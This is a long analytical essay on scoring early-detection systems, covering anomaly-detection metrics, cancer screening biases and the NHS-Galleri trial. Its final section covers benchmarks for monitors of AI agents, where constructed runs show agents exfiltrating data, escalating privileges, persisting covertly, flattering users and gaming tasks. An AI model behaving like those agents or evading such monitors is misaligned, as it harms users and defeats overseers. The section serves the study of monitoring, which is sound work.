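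Reyna and colleagues conclude that utility exposed failures that ROC area did not. That seems right, but the utility score doesn't show what failed. The algorithms' ranks by ROC area at the third system correlated at about 0.94 with those at the others, so the algorithms best at ordering patients by risk elsewhere were mostly the best there too. Their thresholds may simply have been wrong for the new hospital, which would be much easier to fix than a poor model.

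### How the deadline picks the winner

Suppose two detectors each monitor 1,000 people, 100 of whom are at risk. The fast detector flags 50 of the people at risk after three messages and misses the rest. The slow one flags 90 after 20 messages. Both raise 20 false alarms. Following the eRisk convention, the ERDE penalty for a false alarm is set to the share of people at risk, here 0.1. For latency-weighted F1, the "deadline" is the number of messages at which the penalty for delay reaches one half.

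| Measure | Fast detector | Slow detector | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERDE, deadline 5 | 0.058 | 0.102 | Fast |
| ERDE, deadline 50 | 0.052 | 0.012 | Slow |
| Latency-weighted F1, deadline 5 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Fast |
| Latency-weighted F1, deadline 50 | 0.57 | 0.68 | Slow |

Both rankings reverse, although neither detector has changed. With a deadline of 5, the slow detector's ERDE score is slightly worse than the 0.100 that having no detector would score. The measures can also rank the detectors differently at the same deadline. The slow detector ranks higher under ERDE from a deadline of 21 messages, but under latency-weighted F1 only from 31.

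Real systems show similar effects. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) reports that one team's detectors did well on latency-weighted F1 and on ERDE with a deadline of 30, but less well on ERDE with a deadline of 5. A developer who is allowed to choose the deadline after seeing the results can often determine which system ranks first.

### Point adjustment

Time-series anomalies often last for many points, and a detector may flag only a few of them. Under point adjustment, a protocol that became popular after a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues, evaluators count every point in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one. They then calculate precision, recall and F1 point by point. The reasoning behind the adjustment is that one alarm is enough to make an operator look.

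The protocol greatly inflates the score of random guessing, especially when anomalies are long. In a series of 10,000 points with one anomalous stretch of 500, a detector that flags 1% of points at random will flag, on average, 5 anomalous points and 95 normal ones, for an F1 of about 0.02. But it has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of flagging at least one point in the stretch. If it does, the protocol counts all 500 points as true positives, the false positives stay at 95, and F1 rises to about 0.91.

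*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) demonstrated the problem in theory and in experiments where random scores matched state-of-the-art methods. Lyu replicated the result on artificial data in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), obtaining an adjusted F1 of 0.89 from random scores. Some papers still report the adjusted F1. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports it, acknowledges that it can overestimate performance, and adds a stricter measure.

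Point adjustment also gives the same credit for a hit on the last point of the anomalous stretch as for a hit on the first. A variant gives credit only if the alarm comes within the first *k* points. With *k* = 10, the random detector above would succeed only 9.6% of the time. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) applies this limit and counts each anomaly once, whatever its length. Recall is then the share of events detected by delay *k*, which is one point on the detection-delay curve.

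### Range-based measures and their successors

Tatbul and colleagues proposed range-based precision and recall in 2018. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, simplified here, the recall credit for one anomaly is

*α* × (1 if detected at all, otherwise 0) + (1 − *α*) × *g* × (weighted share of the anomaly covered)

The factor *g* reduces the credit if the detector splits one anomaly into several alarms. The weights can favour the beginning of the anomaly, so this is one of the few general measures that can reward early detection. But users have to choose *α*, *g* and the weights, and *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows that some settings give high scores to poor detectors. One such setting combines an *α* of 1 with a version of precision that has no penalty for multiple predictions.

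Later measures restrict or replace point adjustment in other ways:

- PA%K applies the adjustment only if the detector flagged at least *K*% of the stretch.
- Affiliation F1 gives credit according to how close each alarm is to the nearest true anomaly.
- Volume under the surface (VUS) adds a buffer on both sides of each anomaly, where alarms earn partial credit. It then averages the area under the curve over many buffer lengths. VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve and VUS-PR the precision-recall curve.

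Lyu tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on these measures. The table covers 250 series with one anomaly each. A random detector "rivals" real ones on a series if it reaches 90% of the best score among six standard detectors. The last two columns give the results when someone makes several random attempts and reports only the best.

| Measure | Typical random score | Series where random rivals real: one attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
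|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K (*K* = 50) | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

All the replacement measures work reasonably well when only one attempt is made and reported. Selective reporting makes affiliation F1 and VUS-ROC nearly useless but affects VUS-PR much less. A random detector's precision-recall area stays near the base rate, here a median of 0.34%, so even a lucky attempt scores far below a good detector. This dependence on the base rate, which makes the area hard to compare across datasets, also limits the effect of selective reporting. However, on the NAB data, where anomalies are more common, the best of 41 random attempts rivalled real detectors on 25% of series even under VUS-PR.

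Lyu recommends reporting VUS-PR, or PA%K as a second choice, along with the number of attempts behind each result. VUS-PR is also the main measure in TSB-AD, a large benchmark. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) ranks methods by VUS-PR but also reports a full set of other measures, which is probably the best current practice. Yang and colleagues compared more than 20 measures, found NAB and point adjustment especially weak against random scores, and concluded that the right choice depends on the task. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives counterexamples in which the area under the PA%K curve violates basic requirements for a sensible measure.

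VUS-PR also requires a choice like a deadline, the length of the longest buffer, and that choice can change the rankings. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 32 detectors on 870 series. When the longest buffer grew from 2 points to 128, detectors with sharp responses fell from a mean rank of 3.0 to 11.6, while those with broad responses rose from 12.5 to 4.0. The longer buffer also raised the average score of random guessing from 0.03 with no buffer to 0.16. The team proposes AutoVUS, which chooses a buffer for each anomaly and subtracts the score expected by chance. It ranked the sharp detectors first and gave random guessing a score of 0.04. This looks like an improvement, but its designers ran the tests, so it still needs independent trials like Lyu's.

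VUS-PR does not measure early detection, because its buffers are symmetrical and an alarm just after the anomaly ends scores as much as one just before it begins. PA%K depends on how much of the anomaly the detector flags, regardless of when. Researchers who adopt the recommended measures still have to report delay separately.

### One number or several

A single score lets a contest pick a winner, and the sepsis challenge had 88 teams with scorable entries. It also gives developers something to optimise. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, proved that maximising the sepsis utility is equivalent to minimising a weighted count of wrong answers, and trained their model to do that. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) similarly built a modified form of ERDE into training. Without an agreed score, developers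 still trade off speed, misses and false alarms, but less openly.

But such a score hides failures at one stage, just as overall sensitivity does. If 20 of the 100 cases in the example above are faint, the slow detector's ERDE with a deadline of 50 is 0.012 whether its ten misses are all faint cases or spread evenly, provided the alarms come equally early in both situations. Developers who optimise such a score will also tend to improve detection of whichever cases are easiest to gain, which are seldom the faint ones.

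A single score is therefore useful for tuning and for contests, as long as evaluators fix its parameters in advance and report its components beside it. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark of simulated cognitive decline, reports ERDE along with the days from onset to detection and results at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Adding sensitivity by stage would show at which stages detectors miss cases.

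### Explicit weights by stage

A score can also state the value of each stage openly. Let *b*ₛ be the share of all examined units that are cases at stage *s*, *V*ₛ the benefit of flagging such a case, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. With *b* as the base rate for all stages together,

Value per unit = Σ *b*ₛ × *Se*ₛ × *V*ₛ − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *Sp*) × *C*

To use this formula, evaluators need to know how common each stage is where the detector will run, since a test set often has a different mix. They also need to express the downsides of a false alarm, including follow-up work and any harm to the people wrongly flagged, in the same units as the benefits.

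The benefits are the hardest part to estimate. *V*ₛ is the difference between what happens after an alarm and what would have happened without one. Flagging an advanced case adds little if people would soon have noticed it. Flagging an early case can bring a large benefit, but only if the case would have progressed and acting sooner helps. By the earlier estimates, only 6% of 5 mm breast tumours progress. If early treatment saved ten years of life for each of those and none for the rest, the average benefit of finding such a tumour would be 0.6 years, before subtracting the harm of treating the other 94%.

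When nobody knows the exact benefits of catching early and advanced cases, a break-even ratio is often more useful than a score. In the discussion of case mix, detector A flags 40% of early cases and 95% of advanced ones, while detector C flags 50% and 80%. If their false-positive rates are equal and half of all cases are early, C is the better choice whenever catching an early case is worth more than 1.5 times as much as catching an advanced one. If only a fifth of cases are early, the ratio has to exceed 6. A user who can't put an exact figure on either benefit may still be confident that their ratio is above or below the break-even value.

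## Whether earlier detection prevents advanced cases

Catching a case early often doesn't change what happens next, though a break-even ratio relies on the assumption that it does. When a test finds a tumour, it may already be incurable, it may be one that doctors would have cured just as well a year later, or it may be one that would never have caused trouble. All three count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. To learn whether screening prevents advanced cancers, researchers have to compare how many occur in people who had the test and in similar people who did not.

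### Lead time, length and overdiagnosis

People whose cancers are found by screening usually live longer after diagnosis than other patients, but they would do so even if treatment had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, a cancer causes symptoms at age 67 and death at 70. Without screening, they are diagnosed at 67 and live three more years, so their five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds every cancer at 63 and everyone still dies at 70, they live seven years after diagnosis and five-year survival is 100%. The four years from 63 to 67 are the lead time, and the false appearance of longer life is called lead-time bias.

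Screening also finds a disproportionate share of slow-growing cancers, which tend to have better outcomes, because they are detectable for longer before they cause symptoms. This effect, called length bias, arises even if the test is equally sensitive to fast and slow cancers. If 100 cancers of each type become detectable each year, and the fast ones cause symptoms after six months and the slow ones after four years, then 50 fast and 400 slow cancers are detectable but not yet causing symptoms at any moment. If 20% of patients with fast cancers and 80% of those with slow ones survive, whenever treatment starts, survival is 50% among patients who come forward with symptoms and 73% among those found by a first screen. The imbalance is smaller in later yearly screens because they find mostly cancers that have become detectable since the previous screen, about two slow ones for each fast one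 in this example.

Overdiagnosis is the detection of tumours that would never have caused symptoms. It can happen because a tumour has stopped growing or because the person will die of something else first. In the following invented example, all ten additional cancers are overdiagnosed.

| Per 1,000 people | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 10 | 20 |
| Advanced cancers | 10 | 10 |
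| Share of cancers that are early | 50% | 67% |
| Deaths from cancer | 8 | 8 |
| Share of patients who survive | 60% | 73% |

The share of early cancers has risen and survival has improved, but there are as many advanced cancers and deaths as before. A health service could therefore meet a target for the share of cancers diagnosed at stage I or II, like the one the NHS set in 2019, just by finding more harmless tumours. The number of advanced cancers per 1,000 people is much harder to improve this way.

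Nobody can observe overdiagnosis in a single patient, because doctors treat the tumour. Baker describes how to estimate it from a trial in which screening stops and follow-up continues. The estimate is the surplus of cancers in the screened group divided by the number that screening found. At first the surplus includes cancers that screening only found sooner, but with long enough follow-up these appear in the unscreened group too, and only overdiagnosis remains. The estimates are often imprecise. In the Mayo Lung Project, which gave male heavy smokers chest X-rays and sputum tests every four months for six years, the estimate was 49%, and the lower limit of its 95% interval was 10%.

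### The NHS-Galleri trial

A randomised trial avoids these biases if researchers count advanced cancers or deaths among everyone randomised, instead of measuring survival among patients. NHS-Galleri is the first such trial of a multicancer blood test to report results. It enrolled 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77 who had no symptoms of cancer. They all gave blood up to three times, about a year apart, and could still have ordinary NHS screening. The researchers ran the Galleri test on the blood of 71,122 people and stored the blood of the other 71,128 without analysing it, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Prelievo e test multicancro, la verifica invita alla prudenza*.

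The trial's main outcome was the number of stage III or IV diagnoses among twelve cancer types that cause about two thirds of cancer deaths in England, including lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer. The researchers hoped for a 20% reduction (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). GRAIL paid for the trial, and an independent academic group ran it. The company announced the full results in May 2026. The main paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 22 September, and a second paper, on the test's accuracy, appeared in *Nature Medicine* the same month (Gibbs, 2026, *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*).

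The test raised few false alarms. GRAIL (2026) reports 1,801 positive results over the three rounds, of which 937 led to a cancer diagnosis, a positive predictive value of 52.0% (58.0% in the first round alone). Specificity was 99.55%, which means a false-positive rate of 0.45% per test. Over three rounds, the 864 false alarms amount to about 1.2% of the people in the test group. Sensitivity, counted over the 12 months after each blood sample, was 30.7% for all cancers and 54.7% for the twelve chosen types. The 30.7% is lower than the 39.3% in PATHFINDER 2, perhaps partly because the test had already found many of the easier-to-detect cancers before the second and third rounds.

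The next table gives the results for the twelve types as rate ratios, meaning the rate of diagnosis in the test group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio below 1 favours the test.

| | Stages III and IV together (95% interval) | Stage IV alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three rounds | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) | 0.86 (0.744–0.998) |
| First round | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) |
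| Second round | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) |
| Third round | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) |

The test flagged more than half of the cancers of these types, yet people who took it had about as many advanced cancers as those who did not. The interval for the main outcome excludes any reduction of more than 8% over the trial, including the hoped-for 20%.

Stage IV cancers fell by 14%. GRAIL calls this result nominally significant, while Levin-Scherz writes that it did not reach statistical significance. They probably mean much the same thing. The confidence interval just excludes 1, so the result would count as significant if it were the only comparison. But a trial that tests several outcomes is more likely to find a significant result by chance, and by convention a secondary outcome is treated as much weaker evidence when the main one has failed.

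### Why a first round adds advanced cases

The first screen in any programme finds cancers that have accumulated unnoticed over years. Many are already advanced. The control group has just as many advanced cancers, but they have not been diagnosed yet, so the test group initially records more. An extreme example shows how large this difference can be. The test in this example finds every hidden advanced cancer but no early ones, so it cannot prevent any advanced cases. In each group, 100 cancers become advanced every year and stay hidden for exactly two years unless the test finds them. The trial lasts four years, and the test group has a test at the start of each of the first three years.

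| Advanced cancers diagnosed | Test group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 100 |
| Second year | 100 | 100 |
| Third year | 100 | 100 |
| Fourth year, no test | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |

After three years, the tested group has 100 more diagnosed advanced cancers than the control group because the test found them sooner, though it can look as if the test caused them. The surplus disappears once testing has stopped and the control group's cancers have had time to be diagnosed.

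A surplus in the first round is therefore not evidence of harm, and GRAIL is right that later rounds better indicate the effect of a long-running programme. In the example, the ratio is exactly 1 in the second and third years, so a ratio well below 1 in those rounds would be evidence of prevention. NHS-Galleri's ratios of 0.95 and 0.88 are below 1, but both intervals include 1. A drop as large as the one from 1.19 in the first round to 0.88 in the third would be unlikely by chance alone (*p* ≈ 0.03, by a rough calculation from the intervals). The evidence of a trend is much weaker for stage IV cancers, where the ratio fell from 0.91 to 0.74 (*p* ≈ 0.26).

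The length of follow-up after the last test also affects the third-round ratio. If the third round in the example lasted 18 months instead of 12, the test group would have 100 advanced cancers and the control group 150, a ratio of 0.67 even though the test prevents none. GRAIL describes one year of follow-up after the last appointment, but the NHS-Galleri trial team counts cancers for up to 18 months after it, according to the team's public summary. If the longer period applies to the third-round figures, part of the improvement in that round may come from later diagnosis in the control group rather than from prevention.

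### Movement from stage IV to stage III

The main outcome also does not measure any benefit to a patient whose cancer is found at stage III instead of stage IV, because it counts both stages as advanced cancer.

*A Grail Cancer Test for the FDA*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece in favour of approving the test, reports that stage III diagnoses rose by 25% in the test group. Together with the other ratios, this implies that about 44 of every 100 advanced cancers in the control group were at stage III and 56 at stage IV. For every 100 advanced cancers in the control group, the test group had about 55 at stage III and 48 at stage IV, which is 11 more at stage III and eight fewer at stage IV. Even if all eight moved to stage III, at least three of the extra stage III cancers must have another source. Most likely, they would have surfaced at stage III anyway, but later.

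How much a patient gains from being diagnosed at stage III instead of stage IV is uncertain. GRAIL cites five-year survival in England of 64.2% for stage III bowel cancer and 11.0% for stage IV. For cancer of the oesophagus, the figures are 24.7% and 6.2%. Lead-time bias affects these comparisons because survival is counted from an earlier date when the diagnosis moves to stage III. Length bias also affects them, since a tumour that was about to spread may be more aggressive than a typical stage III tumour. The true gain is therefore probably smaller than the gap in survival, though the gap for bowel cancer is so wide that some of it is likely to reflect a real benefit.

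### GRAIL and its critics

Harpal Kumar, GRAIL's chief scientific officer, says that some of the additional stage III cancers would otherwise have reached stage IV, and that others have counterparts in the control group that doctors have not yet diagnosed. Kumar expects more late-stage cancers to appear in the control group with longer follow-up. GRAIL also stresses that emergency diagnoses of the twelve types fell by 25% and that diagnoses at stages I and II rose by 16%. The rise in early-stage diagnoses is weak evidence of benefit, since overdiagnosis would also produce it.

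GRAIL has not always presented the stage IV result carefully. Its third-quarter results (GRAIL, 2026) report a reduction of more than 20% in stage IV diagnoses of the twelve types. That is true of the second and third rounds, but the reduction over the whole trial was 14%.

Independent experts have mostly been less impressed. In the editorial published with the main paper, the answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was an "unambiguous 'no,'" as Levin-Scherz quotes it. Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, called such tests a "great ideal" but said that the data do not support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026). The chair of the American Cancer Society's screening guideline group wrote in NDTV's *New Blood Test Claims To Detect Over 50 Cancers Before Symptoms* that nobody has yet shown that the test prevents advanced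 cancer or lowers the risk of dying from cancer. In LBC's *Blood test to detect multiple cancers before symptoms appear ‘feasible at scale’*, Julie Gralow, chief medical officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, saw encouraging trends towards earlier stages and hope for cancers that have no screening test, but pointed out that the trial had missed its main outcome.

Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were divided too. In September 2026 all ten members of its panel judged the test safe, but only six judged it effective. Seven thought the benefits outweighed the risks, two disagreed and one abstained (GRAIL, *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test*, 2026). Panel members also recommended removing the word "early" from the label, according to NDTV. GRAIL expects the FDA's decision early in 2027.

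The critics are right that the trial did not show a fall in advanced cancers, but GRAIL's explanation is plausible, and longer follow-up can test it. If Kumar is right, the ratio for stages III and IV combined should fall below 1 as undetected cancers in the control group are diagnosed. A ratio that settles at 1 would mean that the test mainly led to earlier diagnoses.

Longer follow-up should also show how much overdiagnosis there was. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives the number of cancers of all types in each group.

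| | Test group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by any screening | 1,173 | 290 | +883 |
| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

The test group had 883 more cancers found by screening and 646 fewer found in other ways. The surplus of 237 (95% interval roughly 70 to 400) consists of cancers found sooner and cancers that would never have been diagnosed without screening. It equals about a quarter of the 937 cancers diagnosed after a positive Galleri result. Median follow-up since the third test is only 17 months, so this fraction can't yet be taken as an estimate of overdiagnosis. If the surplus shrinks towards zero in the coming years, overdiagnosis was rare.

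The *Hindustan Times* piece objects that waiting for proof of fewer deaths would delay approval by years. That delay would do real harm if the test works, and a trial can produce results much sooner by measuring stage than by counting deaths. But a shift to earlier stages does not always lead to a matching fall in deaths.

### An early stage too short for yearly tests

The British ovarian screening trial is a reason for caution on this point. The table compares rates of high-grade serous cancer in women who had yearly blood tests and women who had no screening. The rates are calculated from the counts in Lange and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis. Half of the women were in the trial for more than 16 years.

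| Per 100,000 women | No screening | Yearly blood tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 92 | 158 | +72% |
| Stage III | 477 | 443 | −7% |
| Stage IV | 198 | 150 | −24% |
| Deaths from the cancer | 585 | 547 | −6% |

Early diagnoses rose by 72% and stage IV diagnoses fell by 24%, a larger fall than in NHS-Galleri. But stage III and IV diagnoses combined fell by only 12%. Deaths fell by about 6%, which could easily be due to chance. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of screening, because the analysis left out women who were offered tests but never had one.

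The reanalysis attributes this result mainly to the short early stage, which had a mean length of 0.29 years in the best-fitting model. The limit this sets on yearly screening is easy to calculate from that estimate. If *m* is the mean length of the early stage in years, the chance that a tumour is still early and undiagnosed *t* years after becoming detectable is e^(−*t*/*m*), because the model assumes constant rates. The next yearly test is equally likely to come at any time within the year, so the average chance that it meets the tumour at an early stage is

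*m* × (1 − e^(−1/*m*)) = 0.29 × (1 − e^(−1/0.29)) ≈ 0.28

Even a perfect test would therefore detect only about 28% of these cancers at an early stage. The estimate of *m* is uncertain. The team's second analysis gave a mean of 0.34 years with an interval of 0.24 to 0.59, which corresponds to detecting between 24% and 48% of the cancers early.

More frequent tests would raise the limit, as the same calculation shows for other intervals.

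| Mean early stage | Yearly test | Test every six months | Test every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 years | 28% | 48% | 67% |
| 1 year | 63% | 79% | 88% |
| 3 years | 85% | 92% | 96% |

Quarterly testing would also require four times as many tests and produce far more false alarms. When disease progresses this fast, a test that detects an earlier stage would help more than a better test for the same stage. Some precursors of ovarian cancer seem to exist in the fallopian tubes for six or seven years before they reach the ovary, but the ultrasound used in the trial could not detect them.

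Lange and colleagues used simulated trials to compare possible explanations for the disappointing result. Continuing to screen until 2020, instead of stopping in 2011, would have reduced deaths by at most 15%. Treatment that halved the death rate of women diagnosed early would have raised the expected reduction by 2014 from 11% to only 15%. Extending the detectable early stage to one year, with 70% sensitivity in that stage, gave a reduction of about 20%, and extending it to 18 months gave 25%.

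These simulations assume that when screening finds a woman's cancer early, she gains the difference in survival between early and late diagnosis. Length bias makes that assumption optimistic. If the cancers now diagnosed early are naturally slower-growing, finding a fast-growing one early will help less than the simulations predict. The conclusion that the early stage was too short would still hold, because it is based on the timing of diagnoses, not on survival.

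### Projecting the fall in advanced cases

The five-state model of hidden and diagnosed cancer, also called a two-stage progression model, can project how many advanced cases a test might prevent before any trial has ended. Lange and colleagues did this in 2023 for multicancer tests:

1. They took the rates of early and advanced diagnoses at each age, before screening was common, from cancer registries.
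2. They assumed a mean total hidden time and a mean hidden time at the advanced stage, because registries record neither.
3. They calculated the length of the early stage. It equals the total hidden time minus the advanced hidden time multiplied by the share of cancers that advance before diagnosis.
4. They added tests at chosen ages, with a sensitivity for each stage, and counted the advanced diagnoses with and without testing. The relative difference is the projected stage shift.

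In the fitted model, about 66% of lung cancers advance before diagnosis. If the total hidden time is two years and the advanced part lasts six months, the early stage lasts 2 − 0.66 × 0.5, or 1.67 years. If the total is four years, the early stage lasts 3.67 years.

For a long-running programme of yearly tests, step 4 reduces to a short formula. Write *S* for early sensitivity and *q* = e^(−1/*m*) for the chance that a tumour which is early at one test is still early and undiagnosed at the next. The first test meets the tumour while it is early with probability *m*(1 − *q*) and finds it with probability *S*. A missed tumour gets another chance if it is still early a year later, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

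Share of advanced cases prevented = *S* × *m*(1 − *q*) / [1 − (1 − *S*) × *q*]

The share is the same for advanced cases as for all cases because, with constant rates, a tumour's eventual course does not depend on how long it has been at an early stage. The formula also assumes that a test's chance of finding a tumour does not depend on whether earlier tests missed it.

| Mean early stage | Early sensitivity 30% | Early sensitivity 70% | Early sensitivity 100% |
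|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 years (ovarian estimate) | 9% | 20% | 28% |
| 1.67 years (lung, shorter assumption) | 37% | 63% | 75% |
| 3.67 years (lung, longer assumption) | 56% | 79% | 88% |

Sensitivity to early cases is a poor guide to prevention unless the length of the early stage is also known. A test with 70% sensitivity for the fastest-progressing disease prevents fewer advanced cases than a test with 30% sensitivity for a slower one. At 30% sensitivity, the projection for lung cancer is either 37% or 56%, depending on an assumption that cannot be tested with registry data because of the same identifiability problem.

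A trial with only a few rounds would show a smaller fall in advanced diagnoses, because its first round finds advanced cancers that have already accumulated. Lange and colleagues projected the effect of three annual tests from age 60, with one more year of follow-up, for cancers of the liver, bladder and pancreas. A test with 30% sensitivity to early-stage cancer reduced advanced diagnoses by 22–30%, and one with 70% sensitivity reduced them by 45–55%. At the lower sensitivity, testing every two years instead of every year cut the reduction from 22–25% to 14–16% if the cancer progressed quickly, but only from 26–30% to 24–26% if it progressed slowly.

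The method has passed one check against real data. In an American trial of lung screening, three yearly CT scans led to 21% fewer advanced diagnoses than three chest X-rays, and the model had projected 17% fewer. One success with a well-studied cancer is modest support for projections about cancers that nobody has screened for, because the hidden times for those cancers are largely guesses.

NHS-Galleri used a schedule similar to the one in these projections, but its confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 8% in stage III and IV cancers combined. The comparison is rough because the trial result covers twelve cancer types and the projections cover three, and the two define early pancreatic cancer differently. It still suggests either that Galleri finds fewer than 30% of undiagnosed early cancers of these types or that their early stages are shorter than the model assumed. Low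 sensitivity to early cancers would not be surprising, since in CCGA3 the test flagged only 16.8% of stage I cancers even in people who already had a diagnosis.

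## Test sets for monitors of AI agents

Cancer researchers can study thousands of diagnosed patients from hospitals, but developers of monitors for AI agents have few records of real misconduct. Developers therefore usually construct their test cases, most often by having a language model write or act out a run in which an agent misbehaves. They then know which runs are positive and roughly where the misconduct begins, but their results apply to real misconduct only to the extent that the constructed cases resemble it.

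### Why developers construct cases

In *StepShield*, Felicia and colleagues generated their test runs, although some of them had seen coding agents misbehave in commercial use. They did so because the original logs were confidential, and because real events were too rare for statistical analysis and came without matching clean runs. Running harmful agents on purpose also raised ethical problems.

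Even ordinary failures can be too rare to test on. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) planned to study runs in which agents invent figures. Before collecting data, Dubey set a minimum of ten such cases, but the 55 runs produced only two.

It can also be unclear whether a natural run contains misconduct. Yang and colleagues note that an agent with a bad result may have exploited a loophole in the task or simply been incompetent. Someone who constructs a test case can often rule out one of these explanations.

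Misconduct produced for a test may be easier to detect than misconduct in deployment, just as cancers in already diagnosed patients may be easier to find than those in a screening programme. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured miss rate of one fixed monitor varied widely with how they produced the test misconduct, so a miss rate measured this way cannot be read directly as the miss rate in deployment.

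A monitor's measured false-positive rate also depends on which harmless runs are in the test set. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) allowed monitors to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs. They also built runs in which the agent received a harmful request and refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Most of the language models they tried as monitors flagged 28–48% of these runs. A false-positive rate measured only on ordinary harmless runs can therefore be far too low for a service where agents often refuse harmful requests.

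### Onset, subtlety and severity

To score a monitor by stage, testers need three labels for each positive run, in addition to the fact that it is positive:

- Onset is the step at which the misconduct begins.
- Subtlety is how weak a signal the misconduct leaves in the record.
- Severity is how much harm would follow if nobody intervened.

Subtlety and severity need separate labels because, as with intrusions, a serious event can leave a weak signal. Test sets leave out severity more often than any other label. Felicia and colleagues, for example, count tokens (the units of text that a model writes) to measure how much of a rogue run an alarm would have prevented, and acknowledge that this does not distinguish trivial actions from disastrous ones.

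Early detection is easier to test on agent runs than on patients, because the record of a run preserves every step, whereas a tumour's early stage has passed by the time doctors diagnose it. Testers can cut the same run at any point and see what the monitor would have done with the evidence so far. Once they have labelled the onset, they can use these results to draw a detection-delay curve.

### A test without timing

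*AutoMonitor-Bench* has the simplest design. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign counterpart. The resulting 3,010 examples fall into three categories: safety and permission violations (1,172), sycophancy and bias (962), and specification gaming, or exploiting loopholes in a task (876). The pairing prevents a monitor from scoring well just by learning which tasks look suspicious. The benchmark's metrics are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

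Yang and colleagues kept an example of sycophancy only if the same model first answered correctly and then switched to the wrong answer that a cue suggested. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model had gamed the task. These rules make the labels trustworthy, but they also remove ambiguous cases, which are probably harder for monitors. The benchmark may therefore understate how often monitors miss misbehaviour in general.

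Among the 22 language models tested as monitors, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Each model answered only yes or no, so the team had no threshold to adjust and could not compare the models at the same false-alarm rate. Part of the difference in miss rates may just reflect each model's general tendency to answer yes.

The benchmark also shows that a monitor can improve on one kind of constructed case while getting worse on another. Training a small model on safety violations in code cut its miss rate for that category from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86%.

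The monitor sees the finished work and does not have to say where the misbehaviour occurs. Yang and colleagues chose this design to keep the labels clean, but it prevents the benchmark from measuring timing.

### Timing in StepShield

*StepShield* contains 9,429 trajectories of coding agents. Of these, 1,278 are for training and 7,935 form a large test set, of which 8.1% are rogue. The main results come from the other 216, a held-out set of 108 rogue and 108 clean trajectories based on types of incident not used to develop the monitors. The rogue trajectories cover six categories: data exfiltration, privilege escalation, resource hijacking, supply chain attacks, destructive actions and covert persistence.

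For each rogue run, Felicia and colleagues drew a length of 3 to 20 steps and a random onset, then told a language model to write a run in which the agent departs from its task at that step. Four of the authors reviewed every run that an automated check had flagged and 20% of the rest. They agreed closely on the onset (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but agreement among independent reviewers would have been more convincing.

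Write *r* for the onset and *d* for the step of the first alarm. The two main measures of timing are

Early intervention rate = detected rogue runs with *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3 / all detected rogue runs

Intervention gap = mean of (*d* − *r*) over all detected rogue runs

An alarm before the onset counts as a detection but not as an early one. The next table gives four monitors' results on the held-out set. The pattern matcher has 847 fixed text patterns, and the constraint checker applies 23 types of rule about what an agent may do. The judge is a language model that assesses each step before the agent carries it out. The cascade sends only the pattern matcher's uncertain cases to the judge. The last column is the early rate multiplied by recall, which gives the share of all rogue runs that the monitor caught in time.

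| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Early rate | Mean gap (steps) | Caught in time, of all rogue runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 0.20 |
| Constraint checker | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 0.02 |
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 0.85 |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 0.30 |

The pattern matcher's recall is only nine points below the judge's, but the judge caught more than four times as many runs in time. This supports the benchmark's main argument that a badly timed monitor can look good when only recall is measured.

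Felicia and colleagues put the early rate of a randomly timed alarm at 24%, about the same as the pattern matcher's. That baseline looks too low, because under their published rules for run length and onset, a randomly chosen step would fall in the early window about 37% of the time. Unless the held-out runs were unusually long, the pattern matcher's timing was probably worse than random.

### Weaknesses of the two timing measures

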